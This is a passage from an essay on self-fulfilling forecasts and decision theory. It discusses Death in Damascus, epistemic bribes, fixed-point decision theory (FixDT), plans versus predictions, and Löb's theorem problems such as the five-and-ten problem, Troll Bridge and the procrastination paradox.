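This makes him vulnerable to a clever salesman. In an example from the LessWrong article *Death in Damascus*, the man can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if he survives. If he doesn't update his beliefs as he chooses, he buys the ticket along with his choice of city, then realises that Death will be there and sells the ticket back for one cent. The article considers letting him reconsider until he finds a decision he would stick to, but this problem has no such decision. Stopping at 50% doesn't obviously protect him either, since the ticket would still look worth $5.50 whichever city he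 goes to.

Arif Ahmed's version of the problem adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin that Death can't predict and let it decide where the man goes. The coin gives him a 50% chance of survival, while people who choose for themselves survive only 10% of the time, so the fee seems worth paying. But at the equilibrium each city already seems to offer a 50% chance, so the coin seems to add nothing. *Dicing with death* defends causal decision theory against Ahmed's argument by pointing out that the man can't rationally resolve to go to either city. It accepts that the only equilibrium seems to be one in which he is exactly undecided between them and certain not to toss the coin. Anyone who thinks he should obviously pay will see this as a reason to reject the theory.

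The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a different objection, using a case in which indecision is fatal. Suppose that Death is right only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man if he ends up unsure what he will do. Picking a city gives him a 40% chance of survival, while deliberating until he reaches the equilibrium gives him none. He should surely pick one, even though he will then wish he had picked the other. Schwarz wants a decision theory that could serve as instructions for building an ideal agent, so it must cover cases like this.

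In James Joyce's version of the theory, an agent should act only on assessments that take account of all the freely available evidence about what its acts would cause. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* argues that adding an intermediate step changes what this version recommends, even though the step should have no causal consequences.

Deliberational dynamics helps to explain cases where a first impulse seems foolish. In Andy Egan's example, Mary is considering shooting her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot and doesn't expect to shoot, but she knows that most people who do shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. Under causal decision theory she should at first shoot, and Egan considers this a counterexample to the theory. Armendt replies that once Mary finds herself inclined to shoot, she has evidence that she has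 the lesion, and under the same theory she should then not shoot. In Armendt's view, Egan has applied advice based on Mary's earlier beliefs to a choice she makes after those beliefs have changed.

This is a good reply to Egan, but it shows only that Mary shouldn't act on her first forecast, not that she should keep revising until the options look equally good. The case of Death's sister suggests that an agent should sometimes stop earlier.

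### Revising in thought and revising after the event

An agent can work through all these revisions before it acts, or it can make a forecast, see what it does and adjust the next forecast. The two methods can produce the same series of forecasts, but they require different knowledge.

An agent that revises in thought has to know f, at least for the forecasts it passes through. If it knows the whole of f, it doesn't need to revise, because it can solve f(q) = q directly and choose any fixed point, even a repulsive one. With k = 4, an agent that forecasts 37% and doesn't revise will be right. If it mistakenly forecasts 38%, its chance of acting is about 39%, so the forecast is still nearly accurate. The forecast would move towards 99% only if the agent kept revising it.

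People rarely know their own response functions this well. The writer of the Duolingo forecast, for example, had only one point on the curve. The man in Damascus needs to know how reliable the book is and how much he values each outcome, but not how he has responded to past forecasts.

An agent can revise a forecast in thought without thinking of itself as the forecaster. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* imagines a machine, the Predict-O-Matic, that people consult about the future. To predict how they will react to its forecast, it simulates a copy of itself, which simulates another copy, and so on until one runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy simulating it then predicts what happens when people receive no forecast, the next predicts their reaction to that prediction, and each further layer applies f once more. The machine could also reach a fixed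 point if people kept asking it the same question and it factored in its previous answer each time. Two machines without self-knowledge could do the same by reacting to each other's forecasts.

The post suggests asking the machine what would happen if everyone ignored its forecast. A person could ask what she would do if she had made no forecast. In the logistic model with b = 0.5, her chance would be 62%. That is a useful starting point, but once she adopts it as her forecast, her actual chance rises to 68% if k = 1 and about 81% if k = 4.

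An agent that revises after the event can observe the results, so it doesn't need to know f. But it needs many similar occasions, because a single outcome shows whether it acted, not how likely it was to act. If it forecasts 60% on a hundred occasions and counts how often it acts, its estimate of f(0.6) will typically be off by about five percentage points. Five revisions would take five hundred occasions, which is well over a year of daily runs. By then f may have changed, for example because a runner has become fitter or is no longer embarrassed when she misses her forecast.

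She could instead adjust her forecast a little after every run, up if she went and down if she didn't. On average this moves her forecast a small step towards f(q), so it works like partial revision and prevents overshooting. But chance can now affect where her forecast ends up. Suppose she has the response function with k = 4, starts at 40% and moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome. If she misses the first run, her forecast falls to 36%, below the 37% tipping point. Her later forecasts will then tend to drift towards 4%, whereas revising the 40% forecast in thought would have led her to 99%.

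Perdomo's method also learns from outcomes, and it works even when the response function jumps. It guarantees only that the forecasts match what happens, not that they reach any particular fixed point. An agent's own results also can't show the value of f at forecasts it has never tried. A runner who has settled on a forecast of 4% and runs 4% of the time has a perfect record but no sign that a forecast of 99% would have been just as accurate.

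## Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

If forecasts of 4% and 99% would both prove accurate, a runner can't choose between them by gathering more evidence. Evidence about how she responds to each forecast can show which ones would come true, but not which of those to adopt.

Her Brier score isn't much help either. A self-confirming forecast of q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which is about 0.04 at 4% and 0.01 at 99%. The higher forecast scores slightly better only because it is closer to certainty. If her accurate forecasts were 1% and 96% instead, she would score better by almost never running, even if running would do her a lot of good.

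### Believing before the evidence

In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, the nineteenth-century philosopher William James imagines a climber in the Alps whose only escape is a dangerous leap. He has never jumped so far and has no evidence that he can. Confidence would steady him enough to get across, while doubt would make him hesitate until he was exhausted, jump in despair and fall. James concludes that the climber should believe what he wants to be true, because the belief helps to make it true. James was answering W. K. Clifford, who had argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

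Clifford's rule gives the climber no safe option, because doubt also brings about the result it predicts. But James's example doesn't distinguish confidence that helps from confidence that is accurate. Suppose a climber's chance of success is 20% if he expects to fall and 60% if he is certain he will succeed. He has a good practical reason to be certain, but his certainty is inaccurate because he still has a 40% chance of failing.

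David Velleman argued in *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) that people are free to choose between accurate predictions whenever they decide what to do. On his account, people tend to do what they expect to do, partly because they want to understand their own behaviour. Someone choosing between a walk and a nap would be right whichever they expected. People usually demand evidence before believing something because it guards against false beliefs, but here neither belief would be false. Velleman thinks the future feels open because people mistake this freedom to predict either act for a fact about the future. On his account, they settle on the act that makes most sense to them, given their motives and circumstances.

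In *Intention as Faith* (2004), Rae Langton compared this kind of intention to James's leap and objected that the agent believes first and gets the evidence afterwards. The objection is strong if the agent only hopes the belief will work. It is weaker if the runner already knows that f(0.99) is about 0.99, because she then has evidence, before she adopts the forecast, that it would be accurate. At that point she has no evidence either way about whether she will run.

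In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić defends a bolder view about promises and resolutions that people often fail to keep. A person who promises to quit smoking seems insincere if she doesn't believe she will, and irrational if she believes it despite the statistics. Marušić answers that when an act is up to her, she can settle whether she will do it by considering her reasons for doing it. If those reasons are good enough, she can rationally believe she will succeed even though the evidence suggests she may well not.

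This goes beyond choosing among accurate forecasts. Suppose that 30% of smokers who are certain they will quit succeed, and that she has no evidence that she differs from the rest. Then f(1) = 0.3, so certainty isn't self-confirming. Marušić's charge of evasion applies here too, but if a hundred such smokers are all certain, about seventy will be wrong. They may still be right to promise to quit and to try their hardest, but it is hard to see why they should also be certain of succeeding.

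### When accuracy recommends a false belief

Hilary Greaves asked in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) what would happen if people chose their credences the way decision theory tells them to choose their acts, with accuracy as their only goal. One of her cases, Leap, is a precise version of James's example. A man is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed, so f(q) = q. His expected Brier penalty is therefore zero if his credence is either 0% or 100%. If accuracy is all that matters, being certain that he will fall is as good as being certain that he will get across.

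Her most troubling case is Imps. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out to play.

If Emily believes her eyes, x is 1, and each of the ten children has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best forecast for each is then 50%, which gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in total. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, she incurs a penalty of 1 for that mistake, but all ten will then come out, and she can predict this perfectly. Her total penalty falls from 2.5 to 1, so if accuracy is the goal, it seems she should deny what she plainly sees. Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe.

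Greaves also tried a version of Skyrms's deliberational dynamics. It handles most of her cases well, and in Leap it permits every credence. But she found no theory of this kind that gives the intuitively right answer in cases like Imps. She took this as a sign that epistemic rationality isn't a matter of bringing about accurate beliefs.

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that the question of whether adopting a credence would be a good act has been confused with the question of whether the credence is a good state to be in. They illustrate the difference with Anscombe's shopper and detective. An act is good if it changes the world in the way the agent wants, as the shopper tries to do, whereas a credence is good if it fits the world, like an accurate entry in the detective's list. If God believes that there is light and the belief causes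 light, the belief is valuable because it is then true, and having caused the light adds nothing to its value.

They test a credal state (a complete set of credences) by asking whether the person in it would estimate that some other state is more accurate. If she knows the objective chances, she should base her estimate on them. Suppose Emily is certain of the child in front of her and puts the others at 50%. Her credences then match the chances, and because the Brier score is proper, she would not estimate that any other state is more accurate.

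If she takes the bribe, her credence is 0% for the first child and 100% for the others. But she still has evidence that the first child is there, so she should judge that being certain of all eleven would be more accurate. Switching to that certainty would make her less accurate, because each of the other ten would then have a 50% chance of staying indoors. On Konek and Levinstein's account, taking the bribe is a good act for someone who wants only accuracy, but it leaves her in an irrational state.

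James Joyce replied in 2018 that his theory, which evaluates credences by their accuracy, was never meant to recommend beliefs for their effects, so it doesn't recommend accepting such bribes. Carr (2019) concludes that the standard arguments from accuracy, including the argument that credences should obey the laws of probability, work only with "nonconsequentialist" decision theories. An accuracy theorist who abandons these replies to pick the best-scoring belief in Leap may therefore lose the arguments that made accuracy attractive.

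By contrast, the *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a norm that conflicts with "actualist" ones such as believing what is in fact true, and it tries to answer the objection about bribes. It relates this norm to Barnett's proposal that people may assert whatever would be sufficiently likely to be true if they asserted it. By Barnett's standard, the runner could say either that she will almost certainly run or that she almost certainly won't.

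She has the same freedom under Konek and Levinstein's test. If she forecasts 4%, she knows that her chance of running is 4%, and she expects no other credence to be more accurate. The same is true at 99%. A forecast of 70% fails because she would know that her actual chance was higher. When an agent knows the response function f for a single act, a forecast q passes the test if f(q) = q and fails otherwise. The test rules out bribes and wishful thinking, but a choice between self-confirming forecasts has to depend on something other than accuracy.

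### Fixed-point decision theory

The obvious suggestion is to adopt whichever accurate forecast has the best consequences. *FixDT* (Demski, 2023) turns this into a decision theory, with ideas from Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and others. Garrabrant chose the name, which is short for "fixed-point decision theory".

Most decision theories start with an agent that already has probabilities. Demski points out that this doesn't help when the probabilities affect the outcome. If magic works only for people who believe in it, an agent that starts with a low probability of success is stuck with that probability, and one that starts with a high probability is lucky.

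A FixDT agent starts instead with a function b, which takes any probability distribution p that the agent might adopt and returns the distribution that would then be correct, in the agent's opinion. For a single act, b is the agent's belief about its response function f. The agent then chooses p under two constraints:

- The epistemic constraint is that b(p) = p, so the agent must settle on a fixed point.
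- The instrumental constraint is that p must have the highest expected utility of all the fixed points.

The first constraint takes priority. In Leap, every credence is a fixed point, so a man who wants to live should be certain of success. The smoker can't choose certainty if she believes that only 30% of people who are certain succeed. Emily can't take the bribe, because the child is in front of her whatever she believes. Her only fixed point is 100% for that child and 50% for each of the others.

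The runner's case fits the logistic model built for this reference, with b = 0.5, k = 4 and s = 1, where b is the net benefit of acting. If her utility is that benefit minus the day's random cost and her Brier penalty, her expected utility is about 0.51 with a forecast of 99%, 0.03 with 4% and −0.09 with 37%. Under FixDT, she should therefore forecast 99%. Repeated revision from 35% would have led her to 4%, but a FixDT agent compares all the fixed points and doesn't have to reach one in small steps.

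So far, an agent would have to choose its probabilities and then choose its acts. Demski proposes to combine the two decisions by connecting acts directly to probabilities. Suppose a robot's motor turns on exactly when the robot's probability that the motor will turn on is above 75%. Then f(q) is 1 above 75% and 0 elsewhere, and the only fixed points are 0% and 100%. If the robot would be better off with the motor on, it chooses 100%, and the motor turns on.

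The robot needs no separate list of actions, because its motor is a part of the world that responds to its probabilities, as a typist's fingers might type what she expects them to type. *FixDT* treats a general's troops the same way, since they go where he expects them to go. The theory therefore covers both ordinary acts and cases where a belief influences events more directly, such as when an audience responds well to a speaker's confidence.

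### Whether the agent could learn what it controls

The robot also has to learn that the motor responds to its forecasts. If a programmer has to write this into b, the robot gains little by giving up its list of actions. Demski doubts that the robot could learn this in general, but he offers heuristic arguments, not a proof that FixDT must fail.

The robot can't observe the event's chance directly, only whether the event happens. It can still compare hypotheses about f by giving each a weight and using their weighted average as b. When the robot settles on a forecast of 50%, a hypothesis under which the chance is 33% lowers the average. If the event then doesn't happen, that hypothesis gains weight.

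However, this method may never refute a false hypothesis that hides a good fixed point. Suppose the robot is considering the true hypothesis that its motor turns on if the forecast is above 75%, and a false one that the chance of it turning on is always half the forecast.

If the robot gives the true hypothesis a weight of 80%, a forecast of about 89% is a fixed point, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.44 ≈ 0.89. The robot adopts this forecast, and the motor turns on every time. That outcome was certain under the true hypothesis but had only about a 44% chance each time under the false one, so the robot soon learns which is right.

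Now suppose the robot gives each hypothesis a weight of 50%. For forecasts above 75%, the average is 0.5 + 0.25q, which is always lower than the forecast. The only fixed point left is 0%. The robot forecasts 0% and the motor stays off. Both hypotheses prove correct, so their weights never change, and the robot never discovers that it could have turned the motor on.

Ten trials with a forecast of 100% would be enough to reject the false hypothesis, because the motor would turn on every time, and under that hypothesis the chance of this is about one in a thousand. But the robot currently believes that a forecast of 100% would make the chance 75%, so it can't make that forecast under the epistemic constraint. Any learner can miss a good option that it wrongly thinks is bad, and the usual remedy is to experiment. A FixDT agent can experiment freely only with forecasts that it already believes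 would come true.

*FixDT* compares this to a known weakness of futarchy, a proposal to use prediction markets to choose policies. Someone who bets heavily that a policy would be disastrous can prevent its adoption. The market then cancels the bets on that policy, so the bettor gets the money back and nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Demski thinks that Caspar Oesterheld's design for decision markets may be the best remedy, but has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT.

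Attractive fixed points look easier to learn than repulsive ones. In the logistic model with b = 0.5 and k = 4, an agent that forecasts 90% acts 98% of the time, so a hypothesis that pushes the forecast up towards the attractive fixed point at 99% gains weight. The repulsive fixed point is at 37%. If the agent forecasts 40%, it acts 43% of the time, so a hypothesis that pulls the forecast down towards 37% loses weight, even though a forecast of 37% would be accurate.

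A patient agent might find a repulsive fixed point anyway. At a forecast of 35% it acts 33% of the time, and at 40% it acts 43% of the time. If f has no jumps, an accurate forecast must lie between the two. But the agent would need more than two thousand trials at each forecast to measure each rate to within about a percentage point, and it would have to make forecasts it expected to be wrong.

A published review of *FixDT* argues that an agent restricted to attractive fixed points could still learn what it controls. The reviewer imagines an agent that observes two switches, each of which can be up or down. The agent controls one of them and the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. If it forecasts that the switch it controls will be up with probability q, the actual chance is

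f(q) = ½ + ½∛(2q − 1).

With this function, forecasts of 0% and 100% are attractive fixed points and 50% is repulsive. At first the agent thinks it is equally likely to control either switch, so its overall belief about each is the average of f(q) and 50%, which equals q at about 32%, 50% and 68%. Suppose it chooses 68% for the left switch. That switch will be up about 85% of the time if the agent controls it and half the time if it doesn't, so the agent can soon tell which is true. As its confidence that it controls the left switch grows, the highest accurate forecast rises towards 100%.

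The reviewer then replaces the cube root with a cube, so that f(q) = ½ + ½(2q − 1)³. Now 50% is attractive, and 0% and 100% are repulsive. For an undecided agent, the only fixed point is 50%, so it has no choice of forecast. Any doubt about whether it controls the switch removes the other fixed points. An agent certain of its control could forecast 100% and be right, but if it started with any doubt, it could never gather the evidence to remove that doubt.

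This is also only a sketch, because *FixDT* doesn't specify how an agent should choose fixed points over a long series of decisions. The reviewer sees nothing wrong with an agent that can use only the attractive fixed points. Demski finds the restriction more worrying, because an attractive fixed point may be terrible and a repulsive one wonderful. An engineer can choose a suitable response function for a motor, but a person learning how her confidence affects her has to work with the one she has.

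### Forecasts biased towards success

Active inference, a neuroscience theory associated with Karl Friston, suggests a possible way to make good outcomes attractive when they aren't already. In this theory, the brain predicts what the body will do, and the body acts to make the prediction true. FixDT has a similar view of action, but in active inference the predictions are also biased towards success, so a goal works like an optimistic belief.

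Suppose a student has an 80% chance of passing an exam if she revises and a 40% chance if she doesn't. She thinks she is 25% likely to revise, so she puts her chance of passing at 50%. Now suppose she wants to pass, and her brain represents this goal by fixing the probability of passing at 70%. Her beliefs become consistent again if she raises her estimate of how likely she is to revise from 25% to 75%. If the new estimate also proves true because she believes it, her optimism has improved her actual chance of passing.

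But stopping at 75% is strange, since she would do better to revise for certain. If her brain fixes the probability of passing at 90%, even being certain to revise can't justify that figure. To make her beliefs consistent, she would have to believe something false, for example that the exam is easier than it is. Smaller biases would do less harm, but the evidence about her past habits might outweigh them.

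Demski considers putting the bias in the motor instead. If the motor turned on with the probability that the robot forecast, every forecast would be accurate, but none would be attractive. Suppose instead that a forecast of q made the motor turn on with probability q + 0.2(1 − q). A forecast of 50% would then make the chance 60%, and the only accurate forecast would be 100%, which is attractive and so looks easy to learn. But the motor must somehow favour better outcomes. If it has enough information to do that in every situation, it might as well make the decision itself, and the theory would reduce to ordinary decision theory.

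The bias could also be in the forecasts an agent reports. *FixDT* illustrates this with an invented news network that reports how many bank runs to expect. At first the network follows rules like the two constraints, reporting as accurately as it can and, if several reports would be accurate, choosing the one that leads to the fewest runs. But about 5% more runs occur than it forecasts. Each week the reporters correct their forecast upwards, and the higher forecast causes still more runs. The executives therefore tell them to publish a figure 10% below their honest forecast.

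Suppose that the reporters' honest forecast is always the previous week's total. If they publish it unchanged, 100 runs a week will grow to about 163 after ten weeks. If they publish 10% less, they forecast 90 runs in the first week and about 94 occur. The next week they forecast 85 and about 89 occur. After ten weeks the total is down to about 57. The policy works, although every published forecast is too low.

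Taken literally, the example also allows a better solution, which is to forecast zero runs. If the number of runs is always 5% more than the forecast, a forecast of zero would be accurate and harmless. The reporters don't find this solution because they extrapolate from last week's total, and each correction moves their forecast further from zero. A network that knew how the number of runs depends on its forecast would not need to bias that forecast.

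Demski raises two objections to the policy. First, the published numbers may no longer be probabilities or forecasts in any useful sense. People want probabilities to be calibrated and to give the best expected accuracy, and the network has given up both. Second, viewers may notice the 10% cut. If they correct for it, they will respond to a published forecast of 90 as they used to respond to 100, and 105 runs will occur.

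The answer to the first objection depends on whether q stands for a credence or a report. The network's reporters may have good credences about how many runs will occur but publish a lower number to influence viewers. That number isn't a credence, so calling it a forecast is misleading. An agent might instead bias its own credences. If it knows that it has added ten points to its honest estimate, it has every reason to subtract them again, as the viewers do. If it doesn't know, it is deceiving itself and will rely on the inflated figure when it plans other things.

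### Plans that feel like predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, denies in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025) that people need to bias their beliefs to get this benefit. He says he occasionally gets out of bed by finding the part of his mind that holds his plan for the next few seconds, replacing the image of staying in bed with one of getting up, and letting it happen. The image feels like a prediction, but he regards it as a plan that he is free to edit.

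He insists that this isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy. He doesn't try to convince himself that he is more likely to get up than his past mornings would suggest, and he keeps questions of fact separate from the effects of believing things. People who convince themselves that their beliefs come true, perhaps with the help of Löb's theorem, may get the same result because they overwrite the same plan by accident. He thinks they deceive themselves unnecessarily.

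Yudkowsky also rejects active inference as a general theory of action. He thinks evolution reused some predictive machinery to control human behaviour, and that this reveals nothing deep about prediction and planning. The chess computer Deep Blue kept the two separate and beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

His evidence is introspective, and he doubts that many readers will recognise what he describes. Deep Blue shows that an agent can plan without treating its plans as predictions, but not that people can always separate the two. Kőszegi and Rabin's shopper buys the shoes because she expected to own them, and a plan wouldn't have that effect unless she expected to carry it out.

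*Little Echo* (2025) quotes a maxim of Yudkowsky's: "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." He recommends using a plan to get good outcomes. This is sound advice for the smoker, who can make a determined plan to give up without being certain that she will succeed. It doesn't help the runner choose between forecasts of 4% and 99%, since either would come true. But making a plan to run before she forecasts may settle the choice, because once she has a plan that she expects to follow, a forecast of 4% is no longer accurate.

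Salamon (2024), in *Believing In*, proposes a similar separation, but she thinks the second attitude deserves to be called a kind of belief. She compares ordinary beliefs to bets on outcomes that the belief doesn't affect, and "believing in" something to backing a project on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where a project goes ahead only if enough people pledge money. Believing in a bakery, a novel or a friend roughly means expecting that effort put into them will be worthwhile, and often making some of that effort yourself.

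Predicting something and believing in it follow different rules. Whether snow would be pleasant has no bearing on how likely it is, but it makes sense to prefer believing in good projects. The strength of someone's belief in a project is also different from the probability they assign to its success. The owner of a new bakery may stay committed to it through considerable hardship and still not be very surprised if it fails. Making such a commitment public is often useful because other people may then join in.

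Salamon's main example is a difficult email. If she works as though it will take three hours, she can decide consistently how long to work on each sentence, instead of agonising over one and rushing the next. The email would take three hours if nothing went wrong, but she expects it to take longer, because many things could delay her and almost nothing could speed her up. Three hours is therefore a target that helps her work well, not a self-confirming or even an accurate forecast, and she can keep it alongside a realistic prediction.

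It took her about 20 hours of practice with difficult games before she could try her hardest to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't. She thinks this was hard partly because missing a target felt like a blow to her ego. That gave her a stake in the accuracy of a figure that was never meant as a forecast.

Salamon also suggests a test to distinguish believing in something from deceiving people about it. Suppose the chief executive of a small company speaks enthusiastically about it to her staff. The test is whether her words would still persuade them to work hard if they could see exactly how she came to say them. Her words should pass if she is inviting the staff to join a project that deserves their effort, but not if she has inflated the company's prospects.

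The news network fails this test because its policy stops working when viewers know about the 10% cut. The runner's forecast of 99% passes. She could tell a friend that she chose it because it would come true and she prefers running to staying at home, without making it any less accurate. If someone's f(0.99) is 60%, her forecast of 99% fails if she offers it as a probability, but she could honestly say that she believes in the plan and thinks it has about a 60% chance.

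That answer depends on whether she can keep her target separate from her forecast. If the target motivates her, she can be realistic about her chances without losing motivation. If her motivation comes from expecting to succeed, a lower forecast will weaken it, and her chance of success may fall below 60%.

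## When an agent proves what it will do

A computer program that has access to its own source code may be able to prove how it will act. Such a proof amounts to a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%, which is the limiting case of a self-referential forecast. Unlike the runner, who could choose between accurate forecasts of 4% and 99%, a program that acts on proofs about itself may have no choice of forecast, and it may prove that it will take the worse option.

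### Löb's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Any system that can handle basic arithmetic can also express statements about its own proofs. Let □P stand for "P is provable in this system". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P"), it also proves P. The system can prove this about itself as well. In symbols,

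□(□P → P) → □P.

This is surprising because anyone who trusts a system would accept □P → P for every P, yet the system can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway. If P is the false statement 0 = 1, for example, □P → P means that the system never proves a contradiction. A consistent system can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove its own consistency either, as Kurt Gödel had already shown.

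The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P". It also relies on some basic facts about provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out in symbols. One is that if a statement is provable, the system can also prove that it is provable. Suppose the system has proved □P → P. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable.
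2. From these two facts and the meaning of L, it can prove P.
3. Since □P → P, P is true.
4. So if L is provable, then P. This is what L means, so the system has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by step 4 the system has proved P.

A program can be written to search for a proof that it will turn on a light, and to turn on the light if it finds one. This program will turn on the light, even though it might seem just as consistent for it to find no proof and leave the light off. Its code shows that if "the program turns on the light" is provable, the program will find the proof and turn on the light. By Löb's theorem, "the program turns on the light" is therefore provable, so the program finds a proof and turns on the light as a result.

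Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited time and memory. Suppose two such programs play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Both find a proof after a finite search, so both cooperate.

### The five-and-ten problem

The same mechanism can make an agent choose badly. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

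If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though its procedure looks sensible. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5, since $5 is more than nothing.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
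5. So if P is provable, then P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this from the code.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking won't expose a mistake, because every step is valid. Experience won't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and never sees what it would get. The agent needs to know what would happen if it took the $10, but once it can prove that it won't, the "if" of formal logic doesn't provide that information. In Hieronymi's terms, the agent treats an outcome that is merely certain as if it were impervious to its choice.

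An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem when it is certain it won't take an act. To work out how likely an outcome is given an act, it divides by the probability of the act. This works when that probability is 1%, but at 0% the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. So Levi's warning about predicting one's own choice holds when the prediction is certain, even if it fails for a forecast of 70%.

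A spurious proof can also arise by accident. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev imagines that the payoff of the better option takes a long computation to work out. A genuine proof that this option is better must include the computation, but a spurious proof for the worse option can skip it and so be much shorter. An agent that checks short proofs first may then choose the worse option. If the computation gave a payoff of zero instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice for a bad reason.

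### Ways to avoid spurious proofs

One remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't do something immediately does it. Like Bob, the agent acts against any forecast it can make with certainty. If its proof system is sound, it can therefore never prove that it won't take the $10, which blocks the spurious proof. The drawback is that the agent can't know its own choice with certainty.

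The rule has another drawback, which the post *Troll Bridge* illustrates with results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for taking another route. But if it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In one version, the agent assigns 0% probability to anything it can disprove. If it assigns 0% to crossing, it crosses, which is a form of the chicken rule. Otherwise, it takes the option with the higher expected value. The troll considers the chicken rule a dumb reason to cross.

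Suppose the agent can prove that crossing would lead to an explosion. It would then cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent is now certain of an explosion, so it would stay off the bridge even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit. In a version with learning, an agent could cross safely for a long time, then stop crossing when it finds the proof.

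An agent could also stop comparing its options. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein considers an agent that looks for a proof that some act achieves a fixed goal, such as getting at least $7, and then does that act. A false "if" statement can't mislead this agent, because the proof is about the act it actually takes. But somebody has to set the goal, and if the goal were $4, the agent might settle for the $5. Adding a fallback makes false "if" statements a problem again. An agent that takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better may prove that the $10 would earn it only $1.

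*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses hiding the agent's source code from the part of the agent that searches for proofs. Step 5 of the argument then fails, because that part can't deduce what the agent would do with a proof. However, the agent can no longer reason about itself as part of the world, which some problems require.

A learning agent could instead try each option at random from time to time, as long as it can't predict when. It would soon learn that taking the $10 yields $10. But random trials can teach the wrong lesson when other people respond to the agent's character. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a rare, random theft, which could then go unpunished, but wouldn't hire someone who stole as a matter of policy.

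### The procrastination paradox

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent doesn't take the $10 because it is certain that it won't. An agent can also fail to do something because it is certain that it will. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave the choice to its next self, which runs the same code. It presses unless it can prove that waiting is just as good. It reasons as follows:

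1. If it waits, its next self will either press the button or prove that waiting is still just as good.
2. Whatever its next self proves is true.
3. So the button will get pressed either way, and waiting is just as good as pressing now.

The agent waits, leaving the next self to press the button. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. If there were a known last step, the self at that step would have to press the button, and the earlier selves could safely rely on that self to do so.

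Line 2 is the weak point, because using it requires the agent's system to accept □P → P for every P. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves every P, true or false. An agent that uses an ordinary consistent system can't prove line 2, so it presses the button. But it also can't justify handing a decision to an identical later self, even when that would be safe. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

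They consider ways to allow some trust without the paradox. Each self could use a slightly weaker proof system than its predecessor's, so that the predecessor can prove it reliable. But an agent that starts seven levels up can then hand over to a successor only seven times. Fallenstein also found an endless sequence of systems in which each can prove the next reliable, but only for claims that, if false, would be refuted at some definite time, such as "the AI never destroys the world". "Someone eventually presses the button" isn't a claim of this kind, because however long the button goes unpressed, someone could still press it later.

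Extending this trust to every claim causes a serious problem. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each system in an endless sequence proves the next one sound, the systems can't be describing the ordinary whole numbers. They describe a larger structure with extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones, and a button pressed at a step numbered by one of these extras is never actually pressed.

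Another remedy is to make the agent impatient, so that it values a later press less than an earlier one. It then has a reason to press now, even if it is certain that its next self will press. In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant thinks that this would probably work but isn't sure that an agent should have such preferences, because the agent would have to think it almost as good for a wonderful civilisation to last a very long time and then die as to last forever.

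The effect of certainty on motive doesn't depend on formal logic. Suppose a press at any time is worth 100 to the agent, the self that presses loses 1 in effort, and each self minds only its own effort. If the current self thinks a later one will press with probability q, pressing now adds 100(1 − q) in expected value, which exceeds the effort only if q is below 99%. So if every self is certain that a later one will press, none does, and the forecast is wrong. Certainty that no later self will press also defeats itself, because it gives each self a reason to press.

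### Does self-prediction cure weakness of will?

The LessWrong post *On decision-prediction fixed points* draws a more hopeful conclusion from Löb's theorem. It argues that an agent that models its own thoughts well enough is in effect making its decision, so its prediction and decision should coincide. For example, it says that people who think they are competent try to improve and become competent, while people who think they are incompetent give up. It concludes that people who could predict themselves well enough wouldn't suffer from akrasia (weakness of will), and that they should choose their most productive beliefs.

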